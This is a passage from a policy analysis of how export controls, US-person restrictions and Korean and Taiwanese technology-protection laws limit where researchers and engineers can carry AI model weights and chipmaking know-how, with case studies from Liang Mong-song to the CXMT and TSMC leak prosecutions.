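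In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general argued that a person from a country of concern could avoid the controls by acquiring another citizenship, and recommended a test based on country of birth. The inspector general also wanted a broader definition of what it means to "use" controlled equipment. BIS asked for public comments in 2005, and universities objected strongly. A country-of-birth test would have treated a long-settled Canadian as a national of a country she had left as a child. The broader definition could have required licences for foreign students who merely operated laboratory equipment. BIS dropped both ideas in 2006 and kept the test of most recent citizenship or residency.

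The universities won that argument, but criticism of the rule continued. In 2007 an advisory committee led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It wanted controls on fewer technologies and simpler treatment for employers that qualified as "trusted entities." BIS kept the basic rule, but its AI rule of 2025 also gave some employers easier treatment.

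### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion rule in the last week of the Biden administration. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a category to the Control List for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the threshold now in California's law. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence or an exception. BIS would presume against granting a licence unless the recipient's ultimate parent company was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed places, which included Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

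The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained on chips made with American technology, so a laboratory could not have avoided it simply by training abroad.

BIS chose to control weights because it believed that a rival with a model's architecture and code could not use the model without them. It thought that the architecture was often public or easy to reconstruct, but that a rival without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to produce its own. This argument is stronger for a terrorist group or a poorly equipped state than for an established foreign developer that already has the chips and lacks only the methods. BIS attributed part of closed models' lead to "proprietary algorithmic advances," but it created no licence requirement for those advances.

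The rule left out several kinds of model:

- **Published weights.** BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It gave the needs of small, independent groups doing safety research as one reason.
- **Modified open models.** A developer could add up to 25 percent of the original training operations, or 2 × 10^25 if that was higher, without bringing the model under the control.
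- **Closed models no more capable than the best open one.** BIS saw no reason for anyone to steal weights when better ones were free.

The last exclusion would have narrowed the control as open models improved. In July 2026, American government evaluators judged the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If the rule had still applied, it would have covered roughly the last six months of progress.

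### How the employer's home decided what a person could receive

Without an exemption, American developers would have needed licences to let many of their own researchers handle the weights they were training. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempted "permanent regular employees" of any nationality if their company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed country, including the United States. BIS already made a similar distinction abroad, where whether a company needs a licence to share American technology with a third-country national can depend on whether that person is a permanent employee.

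The table compares the two tests for people working at offices in the United States. The middle column applies to technology that the Control List restricts for China but not for Canada.

| Employee | Employer | Ordinary deemed-export rule | AI Diffusion rule, covered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, permanent staff | American developer | Licence needed | No licence |
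| Chinese citizen on a work visa, permanent staff | Developer with a French parent | Licence needed | No licence |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, permanent staff | Developer with an Emirati parent | Licence needed | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, permanent staff | Developer with an Emirati parent | No licence | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
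| Chinese citizen with US permanent residency | Any of these | No licence | No licence |

As written, the rule would therefore have let a Chinese citizen at an American company receive weights that a Canadian at an Emirati-owned company in the United States could not. BIS was relying on the employer to control what its staff did with the weights, much as an entity-based rule does, and this approach has the same weakness when people leave. A researcher who resigned to join an American start-up would have remained exempt there from the first day, because the exemption did not depend on the start-up's size, security or experience. If she had joined the Emirati-owned company instead, her new employer would have needed a licence to show her its own covered weights, but the rule would not have prevented her from using what she had already learned.

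The rule did include some protection for methods. Operators of certain approved data centres would have had to protect proprietary training techniques, as well as weights, at the highest of three federal security levels. They would also have had to vet staff, denying unescorted access to anyone who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services and running extra checks on anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. Like other security duties, these mainly offered protection before an employee left. BIS set a January 2026 deadline for the main security conditions but stopped enforcing the rule well before then.

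### Withdrawal, and the letters to Anthropic

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed it, including the category for model weights, effective 19 November 2026.

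The replacement covers chips and remote access to them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, the level the 2025 rule used to define one class of advanced chip. The control cannot stop a researcher from joining a Chinese company, but it could limit the computing power available to her there. It would have less effect on an unlicensed developer whose parent is in a country the new restrictions do not cover.

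Between the announcement and the formal rescission, the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much broader nationality rule on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 it sent the company an "is-informed letter," which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that could expose the models' hacking abilities.

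The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order also covered citizens of allied countries. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, selected partners and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

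The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. The 2025 rule controlled the weights and expressly excluded access to a model over the internet, whereas the letter treated access as an export. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a provision about foreign military intelligence. Mondaq describes it as novel both to treat the model as a controlled item and to treat access as an export. The letters never appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, so outsiders had little chance to object before the order took effect.

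The quick reversal for employees suggests that a strict nationality test is impractical at a large American AI developer, where foreign researchers help build the models they would have to stop using. For Mythos, the department ended up exempting people who worked for an approved company, as the 2025 rule had. But the episode concerned access to two finished models, so it offers little evidence about what happens when researchers leave.

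### What the rule does and does not reach

The deemed-export rule has a clear advantage over the duties in California, New York and Illinois because it has no threshold for revenue or computing. Even a new company must obey it if the company holds controlled technology and employs foreigners. The rule also continues to bind a foreign researcher after she leaves her employer, at least on paper, which no entity-based rule does.

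The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to the most common kind of departure. When an American citizen or permanent resident leaves a covered developer to found an American company, she can tell her American colleagues everything she knows without exporting anything. If she had Chinese colleagues, the rule could restrict only listed technology, which would not include most of what she knows about training a model. It doesn't restrict general skill or published methods. The rule also doesn't depend on how careful the recipient is, since its purpose is to keep technology from particular countries. It therefore permits sharing with a reckless American start-up but may restrict sharing with a careful foreign safety researcher.

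The burden falls mostly on foreign researchers. Employers must restrict some of them to certain projects or wait for a licence before they can start, and some employers may avoid hiring them at all. Overcautious employers can also burden people the rule exempts. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export checks had discriminated against permanent residents by demanding unnecessary documents. Universities must also work out which projects have lost the fundamental-research exclusion. These burdens are easier to identify than the benefits, because there is no public count of the technology the rule has kept in the United States.

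Congress or BIS could extend the rule to algorithmic secrets by adding specific training methods to the Control List. One objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that describing a method in law could give it away. Several developers may also have discovered the same method and given it different names. Once a method was listed, every laboratory that used it would need licences for many of its foreign researchers.

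BIS could avoid that by repeating the exemption for permanent employees of American and allied companies. A Chinese researcher could then learn the listed method at an American laboratory and would not need a licence until she wanted to share it with a new employer in China. By then she would already know the method, and the officials enforcing the rule would be in another country. The United States has tried to regulate work done abroad more directly by limiting what its own citizens and residents may do for foreign chip plants.

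## The 2022 American ban on citizens helping Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chip plants. From 12 October an American engineer in Shanghai needed a licence to repair certain machines at an advanced plant, even if a Japanese company had built them without any American technology.

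The 2022 rule restricts "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, whereas the deemed-export rule mostly restricts foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) define "US persons" to also include companies organised under American law, protected individuals such as refugees, and anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer in California on a temporary visa is therefore a US person only until she goes home.

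### What counted as support

Congress had authorised limits of this kind for a narrower purpose in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), the restriction on US persons had previously applied only to activities related to weapons of mass destruction.

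BIS extended it to ordinary commercial chip plants by arguing that advanced chips help China design nuclear weapons and missiles. Because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, an American supplier often cannot tell where a plant's chips will go. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS therefore required a licence even when the American could not determine the final use. The rule covered plants in China that made any of these chips:

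- **Logic chips**, which carry out calculations, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with a non-planar transistor design.
- **NAND memory**, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.
- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less.

"Support" has two meanings in these regulations. For weapons programmes and military intelligence, it includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help. For chip plants, a US person needs a licence only to ship or transfer certain items, facilitate their delivery or service them, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. These are items outside ordinary American export controls, such as a foreign machine with little or no American content. Other parts of the October package dealt with American machines.

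BIS would normally refuse a licence, but it would consider applications case by case if the plant's owner was based in the United States or a friendly country. It expected the whole package to lead to about 1,700 more applications a year, five of them under the main provision on US persons. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For other violations, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.

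### Companies pull their staff back

Companies reacted within days. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, relays press reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its US-based staff to stop dealing with any Chinese customers. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop research. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research, two American equipment makers, were temporarily withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory-chip company.

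The reactions of ASML and Naura are better evidence of the effect of the rule on persons than those of KLA and Lam. KLA and Lam sell machines that rely on American technology, so the equipment controls of 7 October gave them reason to withdraw regardless of their engineers' nationality.

Some companies probably stopped more work than the rule required. On 28 October, BIS said the rule covered people who authorise deliveries, carry them out or service the equipment. It excluded clerical staff and anyone whose development or production work was not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items. Many of Naura's researchers may have been in that last group. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Just the Facts*, complained that this would have been "a nice thing to know" before the restriction took effect.

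The clarification also limits how far the rule can stop knowledge from spreading. An American may not need a licence to help a Chinese plant improve its production methods if she relies on judgement and published research. She would need one to send the plant a foreign supplier's unpublished designs for production there, because "items" include technology as well as machines. Judgement is no easier to separate from unpublished technology here than under the deemed-export rule.

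### The executives with American passports

The rule was hardest on people who ran Chinese chip companies, because approving a delivery counted as support. Cao reports in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several top executives had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China.

Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. Jeong reports in *What about US export controls* that the Wall Street Journal examined disclosures and websites from 16 Chinese chip companies and found 43 Americans in senior positions. Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate of hundreds, which includes other professionals as well as executives. Neither figure shows how many people had to stop working. Some of the 43 may have had jobs that involved no restricted deliveries, and others could probably have left decisions about them to Chinese colleagues.

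There appears to be no public count of how many of them resigned, stayed or changed nationality. The Financial Times reported later in October that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave and that several had already gone, but it gave no total. Executives told Pandaily that renouncing citizenship would be difficult because many had families and assets in the United States (*Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S*).

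Gerald Yin changed his nationality, giving up his U.S. citizenship. He had spent about twenty years at American chip companies, including Intel and Applied Materials, before founding Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. (AMEC) in Shanghai in 2004. AMEC makes etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon. *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the company disclosed the change in its 2024 annual report, published in April 2025. *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (Caixin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Yin, then 82, planned to sell 0.046 percent of the company's shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

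Yin kept his job throughout, and the American restriction now applies to him only when he is in the United States. Someone willing to give up American citizenship and stay out of the country can therefore escape the rule. Yin had also been working in China for 18 years when the rule took effect, so it could not undo whatever he had already taught his engineers.

### The employer returns

A year later BIS largely lifted the restriction for Americans working for Western and allied companies. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) attributes the change to industry concerns about US persons employed by foreign companies. The BIS rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or in a friendly country on either of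 two lists, which include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exemption does not cover companies majority-owned by an entity based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

The same revision extended the restriction from China to Macau and other countries under arms embargoes. BIS also warned that it could blacklist foreign companies that directed Americans to do the restricted work, which gave those companies their own reason to comply.

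The table applies the two versions to servicing a foreign machine at an advanced Chinese-owned plant, assuming that ordinary American export controls don't cover the machine itself. An ASML engineer might still need Dutch permission.

| Person | October 2022 | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American employed by ASML | Licence needed | No licence |
| American employed by Naura | Licence needed | Licence needed |
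| American freelancer working for both | Licence needed for both jobs | Licence needed only for Naura's job |
| Chinese citizen doing the work for Naura after returning from California | No licence | No licence |
| Former American citizen living in China and employed by Naura | No licence | No licence |

An American engineer who leaves ASML for Naura now loses her exemption immediately, even if she still repairs the same machines. Entity-based rules on AI developers have no such effect on people who change jobs. But the exemption depends on where a company is based, not on how safely it works.

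### Former intelligence staff

The United States also restricts some people because of a job they used to hold. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack the devices of dissidents, journalists and foreign governments. In 2021 three of the men involved agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to settle criminal charges. Prosecutors relied on existing export and hacking laws, which restricted particular services but did not forbid former staff to work for a foreign government.

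In March 2022, Congress barred people from doing national-security, intelligence, military or internal-security work for a foreign government, or a company it controls or largely finances, for 30 months after they leave certain intelligence posts. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers. Former staff must report such work for five years, and a knowing violation can bring up to five years in prison. Congress later made the ban permanent for China, Russia and several other countries.

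The heads of the intelligence agencies choose the posts according to how much access they give to sensitive sources and methods. That access is a better guide to what someone could reveal than citizenship, which the 2022 chip rule uses. The restriction is also easier to defend because it comes with the job and, for most countries, ends after 30 months. Renouncing citizenship would not obviously end the ban, though enforcing it against someone who had settled abroad would be difficult.

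The system works partly because the state is the former employer, so it already knows who held each post and can discuss the restriction before someone accepts one. An equivalent for AI would resemble garden leave imposed by law, and the regulator would depend on private developers to identify the people covered. There is no public count of the foreign jobs that the intelligence rule has prevented.

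### Did it slow the Chinese companies?

Chinese companies kept advancing, though they might have advanced faster without the American restrictions. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometre chip before the rule and had many foreign machines. AMEC's revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to more than 9 billion yuan. The equipment controls gave Chinese plants a strong reason to buy Chinese machines, so AMEC's growth does not show that losing American staff did no harm.

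Nobody can use the public evidence to separate the effect of the rule on persons from that of the equipment controls, because the two took effect five days apart and applied to many of the same plants. The United States also put YMTC on a trade blacklist in December 2022. A plant whose output fell that winter might have lacked engineers, spare parts or new machines.

Economists have no comparison group like the one in the Michigan non-compete studies, because every advanced Chinese-owned plant faced all the controls at once. A researcher could compare companies that had many American executives with similar companies that had few, but 43 executives at 16 companies is a small sample, and the companies with the most American executives may also have depended most on American machines. The 2023 exemption does not isolate the ban's effect either, because BIS tightened the equipment controls in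 the same revision.

The rule may still have had effects that production figures don't measure. It could have discouraged younger Americans from joining Chinese chip companies, or persuaded engineers already there to leave. It could also have pushed some people towards China permanently. Gordon notes that more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up American affiliations in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before. The 2022 rule came too late to cause those departures, but it added to the pressure on people with ties to both countries.

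### Extending the method to AI researchers

BIS has applied the older, broader restriction to a narrow part of AI. In May 2025 it warned that US persons may need a licence for work that helps train an AI model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning can cover ordinary employment, which the chip provision generally does not, but a researcher training a general-purpose chatbot would seldom have that knowledge.

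Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would bar US persons from AI research and development in China or with Chinese companies and universities. Congress has not passed it. The bill would cover open academic work as well as frontier training, so it would harm scientific collaboration much more than the chip rule, which exempts published information and fundamental research.

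Copying the chip provision would achieve little, because a departing AI researcher mainly brings ideas and skill and seldom needs to deliver or repair anything. Its exemption based on a person's employer would be a more useful model. Congress could require US persons to get permission before helping to train a frontier model, unless their employer held a licence. This would apply to Americans who joined an unlicensed laboratory abroad and to those who founded one at home. It would also restrict people like Anthropic's founders unless the regulator could license new companies quickly.

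Such a law would apply to foreign researchers only while they were in the United States. The many Chinese nationals at American AI companies could go home and use what they knew without breaking the law. To restrict them after they left, a government would have to base its rule on the work they had done or the technology they had learned, as South Korea and Taiwan do for some of their chip engineers.

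## South Korean and Taiwanese limits on chip engineers

Liang Mong-song left Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, in 2009, joined Samsung in 2011, and has helped run China's SMIC since 2017. Samsung and SMIC both moved closer to the leading edge of chipmaking while he worked for them. Taiwan had no law aimed at chip engineers when he made these moves, so TSMC had to rely on its contract with him and an ordinary lawsuit. Taiwan has since followed South Korea in listing protected technologies, with restrictions that still bind engineers after they resign.

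### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang studied at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, a co-inventor of the FinFET, a transistor with a raised, fin-shaped channel that leaks less current. According to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*, he spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and was one of the main people behind its FinFET process. He left after the company passed him over for a promotion to head all its research. His non-compete clause had expired by the time he joined Samsung's chip division in July 2011.

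TSMC sued Liang but not Samsung. The trial court refused to stop him from working for Samsung, but in May 2014 an appeal court barred him from working there in any capacity until the end of 2015. CommonWealth Magazine, a Taiwanese business magazine, reported that Taiwan's courts had never before imposed such a ban on an executive whose non-compete had expired. The Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. The order also barred him from revealing information about TSMC's research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit them, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

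The order came too late to make much difference. Samsung had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre FinFET chips early in 2015, months before TSMC's 16-nanometre process was ready, and won a contract to make some of Apple's iPhone processors. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports evidence that the two companies' chips had become extremely similar over several generations, but the court ruled only on Liang, not on Samsung as the headline claims.

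SMIC was struggling with its 28-nanometre process when Liang became co-chief executive in October 2017. The company started volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019 and was selling a simple 7-nanometre chip by 2022. Liang wrote a resignation letter in December 2020 but did not act on it. In the letter, he claimed that his team had developed five generations of technology in about three years, which usually took other companies a decade.

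That letter also credited a team of about 2,000 engineers. SMIC had heavy state investment and foreign machines as well, and Samsung had researched FinFETs for years, partly in an alliance with IBM. TSMC regained the lead within a few years despite losing Liang. He probably saved Samsung and SMIC time by knowing which approaches were worth trying, but they hired him because they were already spending heavily to catch up, so their progress does not show exactly how much he contributed. Like A. Q. Khan in Pakistan, he was most valuable to organisations that could supply the money, equipment and engineers he needed.

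### South Korea's list of core technologies

South Korea passed its main law on the subject in 2006, before Liang left TSMC. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2023) lets the industry minister designate "national core technologies", those whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy, after a government committee reviews them. Before a revision in July 2024, the list contained 75 technologies in 13 fields, according to the legal publisher asialaw.

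A company that holds a listed technology must restrict access to it, sign confidentiality agreements with the staff who handle it, and manage those people's job changes. It must get approval before exporting the technology if the state helped to pay for it, and notify the government if the state did not. According to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, amendments passed in December 2024 added a registration duty and let officials order a company to find out whether it holds a listed technology. A company can therefore no longer avoid these rules by not asking whether its technology is listed.

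Staff must keep the technology secret during and after their employment. Anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025) reports that the government raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion. Prosecutors now have to prove only that defendants knew the technology would be used abroad, not that they intended it to be.

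The core-technology law does not let officials veto an engineer's new job. A second law, passed in 2022 for "strategic technologies" such as advanced chips, comes closer to doing so. A company can ask the minister to designate key employees as specialists, then sign contracts that bar them from joining foreign competitors for a set period and require them to report later jobs. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for their entry and exit records. Like an ordinary non-compete, this tracking depends on the employer choosing to use it, but the employer can get state information that a British or American company could not.

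### The secrets taken to CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest maker of DRAM memory, started in 2016 with little research capacity. Son, Lee and Kim (2026) report in *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* that CXMT obtained Samsung's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM in September 2016. The recipe set out about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. A Samsung researcher whom CXMT had recruited copied the key parts by hand into a 12-page notebook just before changing jobs.

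The courts took years to deal with the people involved, and the main case went through several rounds:

- **Kim**, a former Samsung manager, received seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won in February 2025. An appeal court cut the term to six years that July because he had co-operated with prosecutors, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court widened criminal liability in industrial espionage cases. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that Kim's retrial ended in April with a sentence of slightly more than six years, although prosecutors had asked for 20.
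- **Jeon**, a researcher who had spent 28 years at Samsung, received seven years in April 2026. CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won over six years, according to Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*.
- **Yang, Shin and Kwon**, three more former Samsung researchers, allegedly gave CXMT sensitive information. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported in October 2025 that Yang was leading a development project there, Shin was managing a team and Kwon held a chief officer's post.

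Jeon testified that getting Samsung's documents had been CXMT's strategy from the start. As a defendant he had reason to blame his employer, but the notebook's date fits his account. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing the Korean newspaper Maeil Business, reports that copying a memory chip requires not only the recipe but also the designs of the transistors and capacitors, the masks that print the circuits, and the physical dimensions, some of which engineers can work out by taking finished chips apart. The recipe is valuable because it makes experiments unnecessary, and even experienced companies usually need three to five years to develop a new DRAM process.

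CXMT began mass-producing a 22-nanometre memory chip in 2019 and reached 18 nanometres in 2023. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in early 2026. It had also bought patents from the bankrupt German company Qimonda and hired staff from Infineon, Micron and Taiwanese companies, so it is unclear how much of this growth came from Samsung's secrets.

Son and colleagues propose letting Korean courts ban the use of a stolen technology before prosecutors bring charges. Such a ban could have more effect than a sentence passed ten years after the theft, though a manufacturer in China would have little reason to obey it unless it wanted to sell in South Korea. Cases over smaller leaks can reach court faster. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor technology while looking for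 work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

### Taiwan's law on secrets and travel

Taiwan's legislature tightened the law with two sets of amendments in May 2022. According to DIGITIMES, the case of Hestia Power, a chip designer partly owned by a Taiwanese state-backed research institute, prompted officials to strengthen the rules. The company unexpectedly disbanded in February 2021, and its key technology and staff moved to a company of the same name in Shanghai.

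An amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act created a crime of economic espionage. Nobody may steal, copy or disclose trade secrets in a "national core key technology" for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force, or for an organisation that one of them effectively controls. Someone who learned the secret legitimately commits the crime by using it without authorisation, and so does someone who keeps a file after its owner has told them to delete it. TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022) gives the penalty as five to twelve years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million.

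Taiwan's cabinet publishes the list of technologies. The loss of a listed technology must be likely to seriously damage Taiwan's security, competitiveness or economy. The technology must also either need control for defence, infrastructure or treaty reasons or be capable of giving Taiwan a leading industry. The first list, in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. By February 2026 it had 42, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026).

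The second set of amendments restricts travel. People who work on core technologies with a certain level of state funding need government permission to visit China or change planes there. The requirement lasts for three years after they stop that work, according to the law firm Lee and Li. It still applies if they change employers during that time. The rule took effect in April 2023. Travelling without permission can bring a fine of up to NT$10 million, according to the Taipei Times (2022). The rule does not cover engineers who have worked only on a private company's own projects, however sensitive.

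### The Taiwanese cases of 2025 and 2026

TSMC discovered the leak that led to the law's most important conviction so far. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Between 2023 and 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for information about etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process to help his new employer win more orders. They photographed documents for him. TSMC reported the case in July 2025, and less than ten months later a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that three people still at TSMC received two, three and six years.

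The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million for failing to supervise Chen. It was the first company that prosecutors had charged under the core-technology provisions. TSMC had said during the investigation that the subsidiary was not a competitor and that the secrets went no further (ARY News, *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*, 2026). Even so, the fine gave foreign companies in Taiwan a reason to check what new employees bring with them and whom they still ask for help. CXMT faced no comparable prosecution or fine in South Korea.

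In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought the first case about core technology meant for use in China. They accused a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 documents while he and a Hong Kong partner set up a materials-analysis company in China, and sought a seven-year prison sentence. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports that TSMC recovered all the copies. News reports disagree about how many people prosecutors charged, and some give four.

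Wei-Jen Lo's case shows that Taiwan's National Security Act can apply even when someone joins a firm in a friendly country. Lo retired as a TSMC senior vice president in 2025 and then joined Intel. That November, TSMC sued him over his non-compete and alleged theft of secrets, and investigators searched his homes under the Act the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *Taiwan raids former TSMC exec's home in trade secrets probe* (2025) reports that Intel denied he had leaked anything. A job at an American company made a move acceptable under the 2022 American rule on chip plants, but it makes no difference in Taiwan, where the crime covers leaks to any foreign country.

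Prosecutors can still bring an ordinary trade-secret charge when they do not use the core-technology provisions. In August 2026 they charged a former engineer at the memory company Nanya, whom they accuse of contacting Chinese headhunters and then filming confidential documents with a camera hidden in a pile of snacks. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that Nanya noticed the intrusion by comparing the locations of wireless devices with its door records. Employers found the evidence through their own security checks in this case and in both TSMC cases that involved copied files. Such checks would probably have missed the notebook that went to CXMT.

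### Have fewer engineers left?

The convictions prove that people leaked secrets, but they don't show how many engineers stayed because of the laws. Taiwan's Business Weekly estimated in 2019 that more than 3,000 chip engineers had moved to mainland companies. A lower number today would not show that the laws kept engineers from leaving, because the United States restricted Americans' work for Chinese chip plants within months of Taiwan's amendments, and demand for AI chips has since made jobs at TSMC and SK hynix more rewarding.

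Taiwan's travel rule could provide a better test because it covers engineers on state-funded projects but not similar engineers on private ones. Researchers could compare the two groups' later careers, as the Michigan studies compared inventors in different states. They would need the government to release the records, and they would have to account for people who avoided state-funded work because of the rule.

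The Korean cases are some evidence that the penalties did not strongly deter engineers. CXMT paid Jeon an average of about 480 million won a year, more than twice Kim's fine. Prison is a further deterrent, but only for someone who expects to be caught and to return home. The new maximum fine of 6.5 billion won is more than double what Jeon received in total, though the crimes in these cases predate it.

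### Wages, recruitment and third countries

Restrictions on foreign jobs can hold down wages by removing an engineer's best outside offer. Domestic competition softens this effect, since neither country's law stops a Samsung engineer from moving to SK hynix, which agreed in 2025 to share 10 percent of its operating profit with staff. Son and colleagues argue that job bans and secrecy duties cannot by themselves keep talented people. They want companies to offer long-term bonuses, shares and senior research posts without management work, and they want older engineers to have second careers at universities and suppliers. The present system lacks such a path for engineers like Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung.

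Recruitment could suffer too. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) accepted the need for Taiwan's amendments but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology. A travel ban that lasts three years after a project ends gives engineers a reason to refuse the project, and the best engineers can refuse most easily. The counter-argument is that the ban covers a small group and one destination, and that officials can grant permission to travel.

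Others objected that lawmakers would struggle to define a core technology. In Taiwan, the cabinet can widen a criminal law by adding technologies to a list. 趙 (2022), a Taiwanese legal scholar, concluded that the law's instructions to the cabinet were clear enough to satisfy constitutional requirements. 趙 also argued that tighter controls on high-technology industries belonged in economic or science legislation, and that the rules on when staff in those industries may leave the country lacked a coherent standard.

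Chinese companies have also hired through third countries. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council said in 2022 that they often posed as Hong Kong or other foreign firms (Taipei Times, 2022). In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a recruiting office in Taiwan. The economic espionage offence covers such hiring fairly well because it applies to any foreign country and to organisations that a foreign power effectively controls, but the travel rule does not, because an engineer who needs permission to visit Shanghai can meet the same employer in Singapore.

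### Duties that outlast the job

The four main restrictions differ in how long they last and in what they leave an engineer free to do.

| Restriction | Who it binds | How long after the job ends | What the person may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean secrecy duty | Anyone who handled a protected technology | No fixed limit | Work anywhere without revealing the technology |
| Korean specialist contract | Designated staff who sign | The period in the contract | Join a Korean competitor |
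| Taiwanese espionage law | Anyone who obtains a core-technology secret | While it remains secret and on the list | Work abroad using general skill |
| Taiwanese travel approval | People on state-funded core-technology work | Three years | Take a job in any country, though a trip to China needs approval |

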